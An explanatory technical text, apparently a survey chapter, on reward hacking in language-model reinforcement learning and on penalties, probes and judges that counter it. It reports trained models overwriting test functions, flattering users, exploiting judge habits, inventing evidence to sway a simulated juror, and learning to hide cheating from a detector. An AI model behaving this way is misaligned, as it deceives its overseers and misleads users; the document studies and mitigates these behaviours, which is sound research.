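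Accurate scores for helpfulness and correctness will rise together because helpful answers are usually also correct, but scores may also overlap because they reflect one general impression of quality. To tell which is happening, the developer can score pairs of answers that differ in a single quality, which RATE's double rewriting can supply. If a made-up citation lowers the honesty score by 0.3 and leaves the readability score unchanged, the two scores measure different qualities, but if every score drops by 0.3, they all measure the same thing.

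Duplicate scores also give a quality more weight than the developer intended. Suppose a reward model has four scores that all measure substance and one that measures honesty, and the developer weights all five equally. Reply A now gets 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7 and reply B gets 3.0, so the dishonest reply wins. ArmoRM has such duplicates. For instance, it keeps two helpfulness scores because human annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated the other, under different instructions. Its gate can learn to adjust for duplicates, but a developer who sets weights by hand has to group them first.

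### Five terms against sycophancy

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to sycophancy. They wanted to distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence. For each of 800 questions, such as whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, they prepared one set of evidence in favour and one against. The user always asserts the same opinion, speaking as a student, an experienced professional or a Nobel laureate. Each set of evidence also has a *baseline*, the answer a model gave without pressure.

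A classifier then compares each new answer y with the baseline for the same evidence. It estimates the probability e that the baseline entails y and the probability c that the baseline contradicts y. The reward is a weighted sum of the terms below, with the agreement penalty subtracted. The last column shows the results when Mohsin and colleagues removed each term and retrained Llama-3.1-8B.

| Term | Formula | Effect of removing it |
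|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − c | Drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | e | Match with the baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | e − c, only where the evidence opposes the user | Difference between answers to opposing evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24 |
| Agreement penalty | 1 if y hedges, plus the probability that the user's opinion entails y | Generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 |
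| Factual correctness | e, only in mathematics and physics | Match with the baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.15 |

The five terms contain only three distinct measurements: e, c and the agreement penalty. Factual correctness is the same quantity as context fidelity, and position consistency equals context fidelity plus pressure resistance minus 1. The terms therefore probably don't govern independent behaviours, although Mohsin and colleagues conclude that they do because removing each one mainly damaged one measure. The measures in the last column also closely resemble the terms, so the ablation mostly shows that a quantity improves when training rewards it.

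The agreement penalty applies regardless of the evidence, so it also penalises answers that agree with the user because the evidence supports the user's view. The same problem arose with the users who were right four times out of five. The other terms may outweigh the penalty, depending on the weights.

Two more details weaken the results on these measures. First, Llama-3.1's drift on factual questions was 0.030 before any training, rose to 0.143 after preliminary fine-tuning, and returned to 0.031 after reinforcement learning, which therefore repaired the damage from fine-tuning but brought no overall improvement. Second, when Mohsin and colleagues tested their measures on artificial replies, fully sycophantic replies scored about 0.75 on the match with the baseline and 0.77 on the difference between answers, while perfectly resistant ones scored about 0 on both. In their main results, however,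 they treat high values of both as good.

Tests from outside the project are more persuasive. On SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark, hints at a wrong answer swayed Llama-3.1 in 71.5% of cases before training and 55.0% afterwards. Four other models improved by similar amounts, although the training data contained no prompts of this type. All five models still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time. On another benchmark, the trained models validated users less indiscriminately, but they were no better at challenging a false premise or at moral questions. Since the comparison was with the original models, some of the gain may come from the paired evidence and not from splitting the reward. A fair test would train on the same pairs with e alone.

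The first training run collapsed. Mohsin and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to a prompt, here four, and gives each the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The policy drifted towards single hedging sentences of under 60 tokens. A vague sentence contradicts nothing, so it gets the full reward for pressure resistance. Once all four answers were vague, their rewards were nearly equal, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. By then, the KL divergence from the reference policy had jumped to 0.74. The remedy combined the preliminary fine-tuning, a stronger KL penalty and a rule that gave no reward to any answer under 60 words. Answers then settled at about 270 tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.004. Splitting the reward had created a new loophole, and closing it required a length rule that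 was not part of the five reward terms.

### Rubrics and the habits of the judge

A *rubric* splits the reward into written criteria. For a question about chest pain, these might include telling the user to call an ambulance and not inventing a diagnosis. A language model judges each answer against the criteria, and its scores become the reward. Developers now use such rewards for creative writing, health advice and help with research, where no program can check the answer.

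Rubrics are attractive because a developer can add a criterion by writing a sentence, but the same judge usually scores every criterion. If it scores answers that praise themselves 0.05 too high on each of ten criteria, the total is 0.5 too high. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but this shared error grows with the number of criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, to see which habits of a judge a policy will find. The proxy reward is

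clean score + α · b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric, and b is 1 if another judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.5 the bonus is large enough to matter. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on each feature in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, which made eight runs.

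The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format in the health task, which Wang and colleagues suspect were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in time. The table shows when exploitation began in the other six. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

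| Feature | Task | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessings | Health | 68 | 1.02 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner the more it went along with good answers. Six runs are few, but the covariance formula predicts this pattern. For small changes, the growth of b depends on

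Cov(b, clean score) + α · p(1 − p),

where p is the share of answers with the feature. A feature that accompanies good work gets a push from the clean score as well as from the bonus. Self-praise was commoner in poor answers, so the clean score initially held it back. The formula also fits the suspicion about rare features: with α = 0.5, the bonus contributes 0.125 when half of the answers have the feature and about 0.01 when 2% do. The delay is not much comfort, though, since self-praise took over in both tasks eventually.

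After that, the easier a habit was to produce, the faster it spread. When asked directly, the model wrote the particular words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but it produced the format in only 66% of attempts. The format therefore spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

The policies also got worse at their tasks. On health questions, training on the clean score alone raised the benchmark result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But several of the exploiting policies declined little on Arena-Hard, a general test that another language model marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the marking model may give higher marks for the same habits, in which case a developer relying on Arena-Hard would have missed the problem.

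In an ordinary rubric system, nobody can see the clean score separately. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a language-model agent only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the training logs and asked it to find the step where exploitation began. The best version, which compared early answers with late ones, came within 20 steps of that point in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the run with the fixed format, where the change was gradual. Monitors that judged answers one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run contained only one planted habit, and the agent has not been tested on a judge with several at once.

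## Penalising the harmful part

A developer who can score a harmful feature separately can subtract that score from the reward. The difficulties are choosing how much to subtract and handling scoring errors.

### How large the penalty should be

In the example of informativeness and unwarranted confidence, the proxy adds 0.5 per unit of confidence. Subtracting 0.5 brings that weight to zero, but confidence still rises by 0.4 because it is correlated with informativeness. To keep confidence at its level before training, the developer has to give it a net weight of −0.4.

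The table shows the effect of different penalties with β = 1. A larger penalty can also move the policy further from the reference, so the last column subtracts the KL term from the gain in true reward. Training on the true reward would maximise that difference.

| Penalty per unit of confidence | Resulting weight | Change in informativeness | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | After the KL charge |
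|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | +0.84 | 0 | +0.84 | +0.42 |
| 1.5 | −1 | +0.60 | −0.60 | +1.20 | +0.60 |
| 2.5 | −2 | +0.20 | −1.60 | +1.80 | +0.10 |

The best penalty is 1.5, which reproduces the true weights. To choose it, the developer must know how much harm a unit of confidence does. A penalty of 0.9 is easier to find, because the developer only has to measure confidence and raise the penalty until confidence stops increasing.

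The last row looks better than it is. The example counts every reduction in confidence as an improvement, but answers that sounded much less sure than the evidence warranted would be unhelpful. The penalty has also removed most of the gain in informativeness. Penalties often affect correlated features in this way.

The stronger the correlation between informativeness and confidence, the more informativeness the developer gives up. If the correlation is ρ, keeping confidence unchanged requires a weight of −ρ on confidence and leaves a gain in informativeness of 1 − ρ². That gain is 0.84 when ρ = 0.4 but only 0.36 when ρ = 0.8. When a harmful feature is this strongly correlated with a good one, looking for a more specific feature is usually better than raising the penalty.

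### How annotators' bias becomes a reward gap

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues trace the harmful weight back to the people who compare answers and then calculate the penalty that would offset it. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. An agreeing answer endorses the belief and a correcting answer does not. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one. The annotators' bias on the prompt is

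B(x) = average of log(P / (1 − P)),

taken over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers from the reference policy. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, B is 0.41.

With unlimited data, and if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly, B equals the *reward gap*, which is the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. The fitting step adds no bias of its own. If the model fits only approximately, the gap is at least

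B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the allowance for error is 0.22. Annotators who chose agreement at least 56% of the time in every pair would then certainly produce a reward gap in its favour.

Counting how often agreement wins is not enough, though. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is −0.09 because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Sycophancy should therefore fall according to the rule of thumb for weak optimisation. But at β = 1, a policy that started by agreeing half the time would agree 57% of the time, because training can remove the absurd answers and keep the plausible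 ones. A developer should therefore check the spread of rewards among agreeing answers as well as their average.

Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. It would be worth testing, because ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect users' judgements of answers to their own prompts.

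They measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake over correction. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often after a challenge than after a suggestion.

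The gap also predicted how best-of-N selection would affect sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues increased N, answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. The answers used to measure the gap came from a different base model, which suggests that a developer can measure it before training the policy. But those answers were written on instruction, and a policy's own agreeing answers may be subtler and score differently.

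### The smallest correction that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. Many policies meet that condition, including the reference policy itself, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. This preserves as much as possible of the other behaviour that training on the reward produces.

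The answer turns out to be ordinary training with a penalty. On prompts where the user is wrong, the reward becomes

R(x,y) − λ(x) · A(x,y),

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(R/β) over the agreeing and correcting answers of the reference policy. (As before, β here is the inverse of the β in their paper.) Subtracting λ divides the weight of every agreeing answer by m₁/m₀, which cancels the advantage that the reward gave to agreement.

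The penalty depends on the strength of optimisation. In the earlier example, every honest answer scored 1, while nine in ten sycophantic answers scored 0 and the rest scored 5. At β = 5, m₁ is smaller than m₀, so no penalty is needed. At β = 1, the penalty is log(15.74/2.72) = 1.76, and at β = 0.2 it is 3.54. A developer who lowers β partway through a project has to recalculate the penalty.

With the penalty of 1.76, half of the answers are sycophantic, as they were before training. But the penalty is the same for every sycophantic answer, so training still favours those that score 5, and their share of the sycophantic answers grows from 10% to 94%. If these answers score highly because they flatter most skilfully, the policy does more harm than before training, even though it is sycophantic just as often.

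The condition also permits whatever sycophancy the reference policy already has. To bring agreement down from a share p to a smaller share q, the same algebra gives

λ = β · log[p(1 − q)m₁ / ((1 − p)q m₀)].

In the example, getting from 50% to 10% at β = 1 takes a penalty of 3.95.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, set so that agreement does not rise on average. However, agreement can still rise sharply on some of these prompts. Suppose agreement scores 1 point higher than correction on 35% of them and half a point lower on the rest, and the reference policy agrees half the time. Training at β = 1 without any penalty raises agreement to 73% on the first group and lowers it to 38% on the rest, for an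 average of 50.1%. Because the average barely rises, the calculated penalty is close to zero, even though the policy has become much more sycophantic on the first group. Grouping the prompts by whether agreement or correction scores higher, and setting a penalty for each group, would avoid this.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the policy's other qualities than a cruder one.

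### Fixed penalties and adjustable ones

A fixed penalty states how much reward a unit of harm should cost. A constraint states how much harm is acceptable and lets training find the cost. The developer asks for the highest reward, less the KL charge, for which the average of a harm score C stays below a limit d. Training then alternates between improving the policy on R − λC and updating the penalty:

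λ ← max{0, λ + η · (average of C − d)}.

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. In the two-feature example, with a limit of no increase in confidence and η = 0.5, λ would go from 0 to 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79 and then settle at 0.9, provided the policy had time to adapt between updates.

Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The developers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements, and training adjusted λ to keep the average cost within a limit. The single penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived in 2026 is the value at which λ would settle if the limit were the reference policy's own rate of agreement.

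An adjustable penalty is most useful when conditions change during training. Suppose a developer will accept a rise of up to 0.2 in unwarranted confidence. A fixed penalty of 0.7 limits the rise to 0.2 at β = 1, but allows a rise of 0.4 at β = 0.5. Under a constraint, the penalty would increase to 0.8 and keep the rise at 0.2. Developers can also often agree more easily on a limit, such as endorsing at most 2% of false claims, than on how many points of helpfulness one false endorsement is worth.

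Constraints have their own problems. If the policy cannot meet the limit, λ keeps growing until it overwhelms the rest of the reward. The policy also responds late to changes in λ, so both can oscillate. And once the policy meets a limit on average harm, the constraint does not push it to reduce harm further, even when it could do so by sacrificing very little reward. In the two-feature example, the constraint stops at a true gain of 0.84, while the correct fixed penalty reaches 1.2. A developer who has good estimates of both columns in the table of features should therefore use them to set a fixed penalty. A constraint is better when only the proxy column is reliable.

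### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that somebody can tell which answers are harmful. In practice, a detector does this and makes mistakes. Let t be its hit rate, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. Suppose a harmful reply earns Δ more proxy reward than a harmless one, and each flag costs λ. On average, the harmful reply loses λt and the harmless reply loses λf. The harmful reply stops being the better choice when

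Δ − λt < −λf, which means λ > Δ / (t − f).

The table takes Δ = 0.6.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty must exceed | Average loss to a harmless reply at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

If the two rates are equal, no penalty is large enough.

Three harmless replies in ten lose 3 points and the other seven lose nothing, for an average loss of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change what the policy learns, but these uneven losses can. If the false alarms fall at random, they add five times as much noise as those of the better detector in the second row, and learning slows down. If they fall mostly on one kind of reply, such as those that agree with a user who is right, the policy learns to avoid that kind. It may also drift towards vague replies that are never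 flagged, since useful replies lose 0.9 on average.

The required penalty does not depend on how common the harm is, but the share of flagged replies that are harmful does. When one reply in ten is harmful, the detector in the second row flags 8 harmful replies and 9 harmless ones in every hundred. Once training has reduced the harmful share to one in a hundred, the detector flags about 12 harmless replies for each harmful one. Almost all the replies penalised are then harmless, so the developer should keep checking which harmless replies are being flagged.

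Δ, t and f all need to be measured on the policy's own answers. Rewriting answers in pairs gives Δ, and people can estimate t and f by labelling a sample of flagged and unflagged answers. The estimates go out of date as the policy changes.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can exclude a flagged answer from training instead of penalising it. A small example shows how the two options differ under GRPO, which judges each answer against the average of its group. Suppose a group contains four answers to a programming problem. Two are cheats and one is a correct solution, and each of these earns 3.5 points. The fourth is a failed attempt that earns 0.5. The detector catches one of the cheats.

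If the developer discards the caught cheat, the remaining three average 2.5 and the missed cheat is 1 point above that, so training makes cheating more likely. If the developer instead penalises the caught cheat by 3 points, the average of all four is 2. The missed cheat is then 1.5 above average and the caught one 1.5 below, so their effects roughly cancel. Discarding can only slow the growth of a behaviour that the detector sometimes misses, whereas a penalty can reverse it. However, discarding does less damage when the detector wrongly flags a correct solution, because the solution is wasted but training does not push the policy away from it.

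Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They built three tasks with a flaw in the reward:

- In programming, the model earns 3 points if its code passes the tests and 0.5 if it compiles. It can also overwrite the function that runs the tests.
- In medical chat, the patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the answer is otherwise wrong.
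- In writing biographies, the model earns reward for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the text. It can get a higher total by adding invented facts.

The medical task shows that a reward can easily encourage sycophancy even when it gives more points for the truth. Always agreeing with the patient earns 1 point half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. A model that answered independently and earned nothing when wrong would have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better.

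Wong and colleagues used two detectors: a language model that judged the answers, and a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input. They set each to flag about 5% of harmless examples and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. In the programming task, most runs with simple penalties based on either detector still ended in reward hacking. After training with the judge, the policy solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole. After training with the probe, it solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

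To see how much accuracy mattered, they also simulated detectors by randomly flipping correct labels. When cheating begins to spread, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, while a cheat's is 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, honesty earns more, with an expected reward of 1.25 against 0.8 for cheating. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 on average and honesty 0.65, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.95/0.4, or about 4.9, for honesty to earn more.

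The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in training. Four of the judges that Wong and colleagues tried did about equally well on the fixed test, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%.

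Weak penalties and detectors that rarely flagged anything did not reduce cheating. Stronger signals worked better up to a point, but when the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution and scaled with the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with a policy that produced only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers was no better than penalising them when the judge did the flagging, and with the probe, in some runs the policy still learned to cheat. Penalising flagged answers can teach a policy to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up, which is one reason Wong and colleagues recommend discarding them when the detector is a probe.

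Making the problems easier also reduced cheating. Without a detector, all the runs learned to cheat on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where cheating began about 70 steps later. The penalty formula suggests this is because cheating has a smaller advantage when the model can solve more of the problems. If the model solves a share s of them, cheating earns 3(1 − s) more than an honest attempt. The model began by solving 20% of the hardest set, so with a detector that is right 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 3. It began at 49% on the easiest set, where a penalty of about 1.9 is enough. A developer can therefore reduce the need for a penalty by giving the model more chances to earn the reward honestly.

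Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two tasks. They made the detectors flag more answers and replaced hard questions with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and discarded the answers the probe flagged.

| Task and detector | Simple penalty | Improved design, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction in sycophancy | Sycophancy down 22.4 points, performance down 1.2 |
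| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Sycophancy down 23.2 points, no loss of performance |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction in invention | Reward hacking down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction in invention | Reward hacking down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. The probe did badly on biographies because it detected 68% of the problem answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy trained. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the penalty would have to be two and a half times as large to make up for that drop.

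The claims for this work have become more modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version with two tasks, reported that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the flaw and did not significantly increase reward hacking. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that reward hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version says only that some interventions returned reward hacking to its level before training, and that no method fully removed it without some loss of performance. All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and from loopholes the researchers defined in advance.

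*Countdown-Code* (2026) had more success with fixed penalties on a Qwen2.5-7B model whose preliminary fine-tuning data included examples of hacking. Penalties of several sizes brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. Performance on the real task kept improving, which it did not do with *inoculation prompting*. That method tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, in the hope that the model will not use it without such an instruction. The penalties relied on knowing when the model had cheated, so the experiment is little evidence of how well they would work with a fallible detector. Deleting the examples of hacking before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, so a developer may not need a penalty when the harmful behaviour comes from the fine-tuning data.

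### Penalties based on internal signals

Some probes need no labelled examples of the harmful behaviour. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about programming. In one pair, someone measured on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each sentence and averaged the differences over 60 of the pairs to get a direction in the model's activations, which they call the shortcut direction. It ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

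During training, they scored each answer by how far the model's internal state pointed in this direction. They converted the scores into z, the number of standard deviations above the average for the group, and penalised only answers with a positive z. They tried two formulas:

- additive: R′ = R − α · z
- multiplicative: R′ = R · (1 − α · σ(z))

Both leave the reward unchanged when z is zero or negative. The task was again programming with a test function the model could overwrite, and α was 2. The judge in the table is Claude Haiku 4.5. Wu and Tang asked it in general terms whether an answer exploited the evaluator.

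| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive internal penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative internal penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

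Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative formula's success to the fact that it penalises cheats with high rewards the most. For example, a successful cheat earns 3.5. If its z is 1 and α is 2, the additive penalty leaves it with 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. The multiplicative formula multiplies 3.5 by 1 − 2 × 0.73, which gives −1.6. With α = 1, the cheat would keep 0.9 and still beat the failed attempt. This fits another result for Phi-4-mini, where cheating fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2 and hardly changed at larger values. With the additive formula, the share of problems solved declined when α rose from 2 to 5.

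The multiplicative formula also penalises honest answers heavily. With α = 2, a correct solution whose z is barely above zero loses its entire reward, and in a group with no cheating, about half the answers have a positive z. Yet when Wu and Tang used the formula in training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems, almost the same as without a penalty. The mistaken penalties were probably close to random, so they added noise without teaching the model to avoid anything in particular.

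A shortcut direction found in general sentences could be useful when a developer does not know what form the cheating will take. But even with the best version, the model still cheated in 15% to 25% of its answers. The runs also lasted 200 steps, half as long as Wong and colleagues' programming runs, in which most policies trained with a simple probe penalty ended up cheating. Longer runs with more seeds would show whether the better results last.

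### Writing new penalties during training

A fixed list of penalties covers only the behaviours that somebody expected. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize that adds to the list while the policy is training. At step t, the reward is

R_t(x,y) = R(x,y) − λ · Σ h_j(x,y),

where R is the score from an ordinary reward model, the sum runs over the penalties active at that step, and h_j is 1 if a judge finds behaviour j in the answer and 0 if it does not. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for every behaviour. The list changes as follows:

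1. Every five steps, a large language model, the *proposer*, reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and the current list. Labels show which answers scored above their group's average, since those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. The proposer describes flaws that it finds in the high-scoring answers. It must find a flaw in answers to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects descriptions that overlap with an existing penalty. At most one new penalty enters the list each time.
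3. A smaller language model checks every training answer against the whole list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

The proposer runs in the background, so training does not wait for it. Baldo and colleagues tested the method on clinical counselling and creative writing with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They estimated the true reward with separate benchmarks. In MindEval, a judge rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing is scored from 0 to 100. In the table, "End" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

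| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: end | Writing: best | Writing: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the proxy score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. Dynalize ended with slightly lower proxy scores and better answers. A developer could have gained about two-thirds of its final advantage in counselling, and three-fifths in writing, by stopping ordinary training at its best point. But finding that point requires a trustworthy benchmark, and Dynalize still did better than the model stopped there.

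The language model GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark's judge, which could have favoured Dynalize, but Dynalize's advantage was at least as large when two other models rated the same counselling conversations. A stronger concern is that one of MindEval's five scales measures whether replies are natural and not formulaic, which is close to what many of the penalties target. Dynalize gained 1.14 points on that scale and between 0.19 and 0.35 on the others.

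The penalties target habits that would be harmless in a single reply. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty covered it, and then declined. The method can act only after a behaviour has become common enough for the proposer to detect.

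Rarer habits, such as excessive reassurance, disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. The most common ones became much less frequent but persisted until the end. They included asking several questions at once, opening with filler and telling patients what they had realised before the patients said so. The average reply still triggered between one and two of the listed criteria, compared with more than four under the reward model alone.

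The formula for fallible detectors may explain why some habits persist. If the judge catches 80% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, a penalty of 0.5 reduces a habit's advantage by only 0.35 on average, so a habit that adds more than that to the reward model's score would still increase the total reward. Raising λ separately for each persistent habit, as a constraint would, might remove the remaining ones, but Baldo and colleagues did not try this.

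Adding penalties together can also penalise the same behaviour more than once. Four of the twenty penalties for counselling concern explanations of how or why a technique works, although the second check was supposed to prevent overlap. One such explanation could therefore lower a reply's score by several half-points while those penalties were active. Patients sometimes want to know why an exercise should help, and a counsellor trained in this way may be less likely to tell them.

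Baldo and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, correcting the reward model once and then training as usual. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000, each pairing a good reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered some. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy still hacked the new reward model, mostly through different habits. Training on multi-turn conversations did not prevent the problem either. In both cases, adding Dynalize gave better results than the reward model alone.

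Both the proposer and the judge rely on what they can see in the text. They can notice that a reply asks three questions at once, but may not notice that it cites a study that does not exist. A penalty can catch made-up citations only if somebody checks whether the studies exist.

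## When good and harmful means reach the same rewarded outcome

A reward for closing a sale, like a mark for a proof's final answer, has no separate term for dishonesty that the developer could remove. The developer has to either add information about the method used or change which consequences of the policy's actions earn reward. Information about the method is easiest to get when someone can check each claim against a complete list of the facts.

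### A prosecutor rewarded for changing minds

Wei and colleagues built a setting of this kind from 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence. The policy plays the prosecutor, and a larger language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror. The prosecutor argues three times, and after each argument the juror reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

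R = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · F,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third argument, and F is a score for following the required format. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant is guilty or whether the prosecutor's evidence exists.

A neutral juror starts with a 0.5 belief in guilt and a stubborn one with 0.1. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, so after training, a juror who began 10% sure of guilt ended about 96% sure on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

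In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B told the juror about a handwritten note, which it treated as a confession, and about surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list of evidence, and the trial took place before 1914, when no pub had video surveillance. The model's instructions required it to be honest about what it presented.

Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to convince. The smaller model gave false information in 73% of games after training with the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn one. Wong and colleagues similarly found that cheating on programming problems spread faster when the problems were hard to solve honestly. The models trained with the jurors also fabricated more on tasks outside their training data, when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house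 or a patient to change their diet.

The juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented exhibit counted as much as a real one. Fabrication would probably have earned less reward if the juror could have checked the record. The experiment shows what a policy learns when its listener cannot catch it lying. Many real listeners are in that position, but not all.

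### Sound and dishonest strategies both paid

To find out which methods the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies, classing 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive and include telling the juror what probability to report, posing as an official and misstating the burden of proof. The aligned group includes time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear, so a policy that uses only aligned strategies may still persuade in ways many people would object to.

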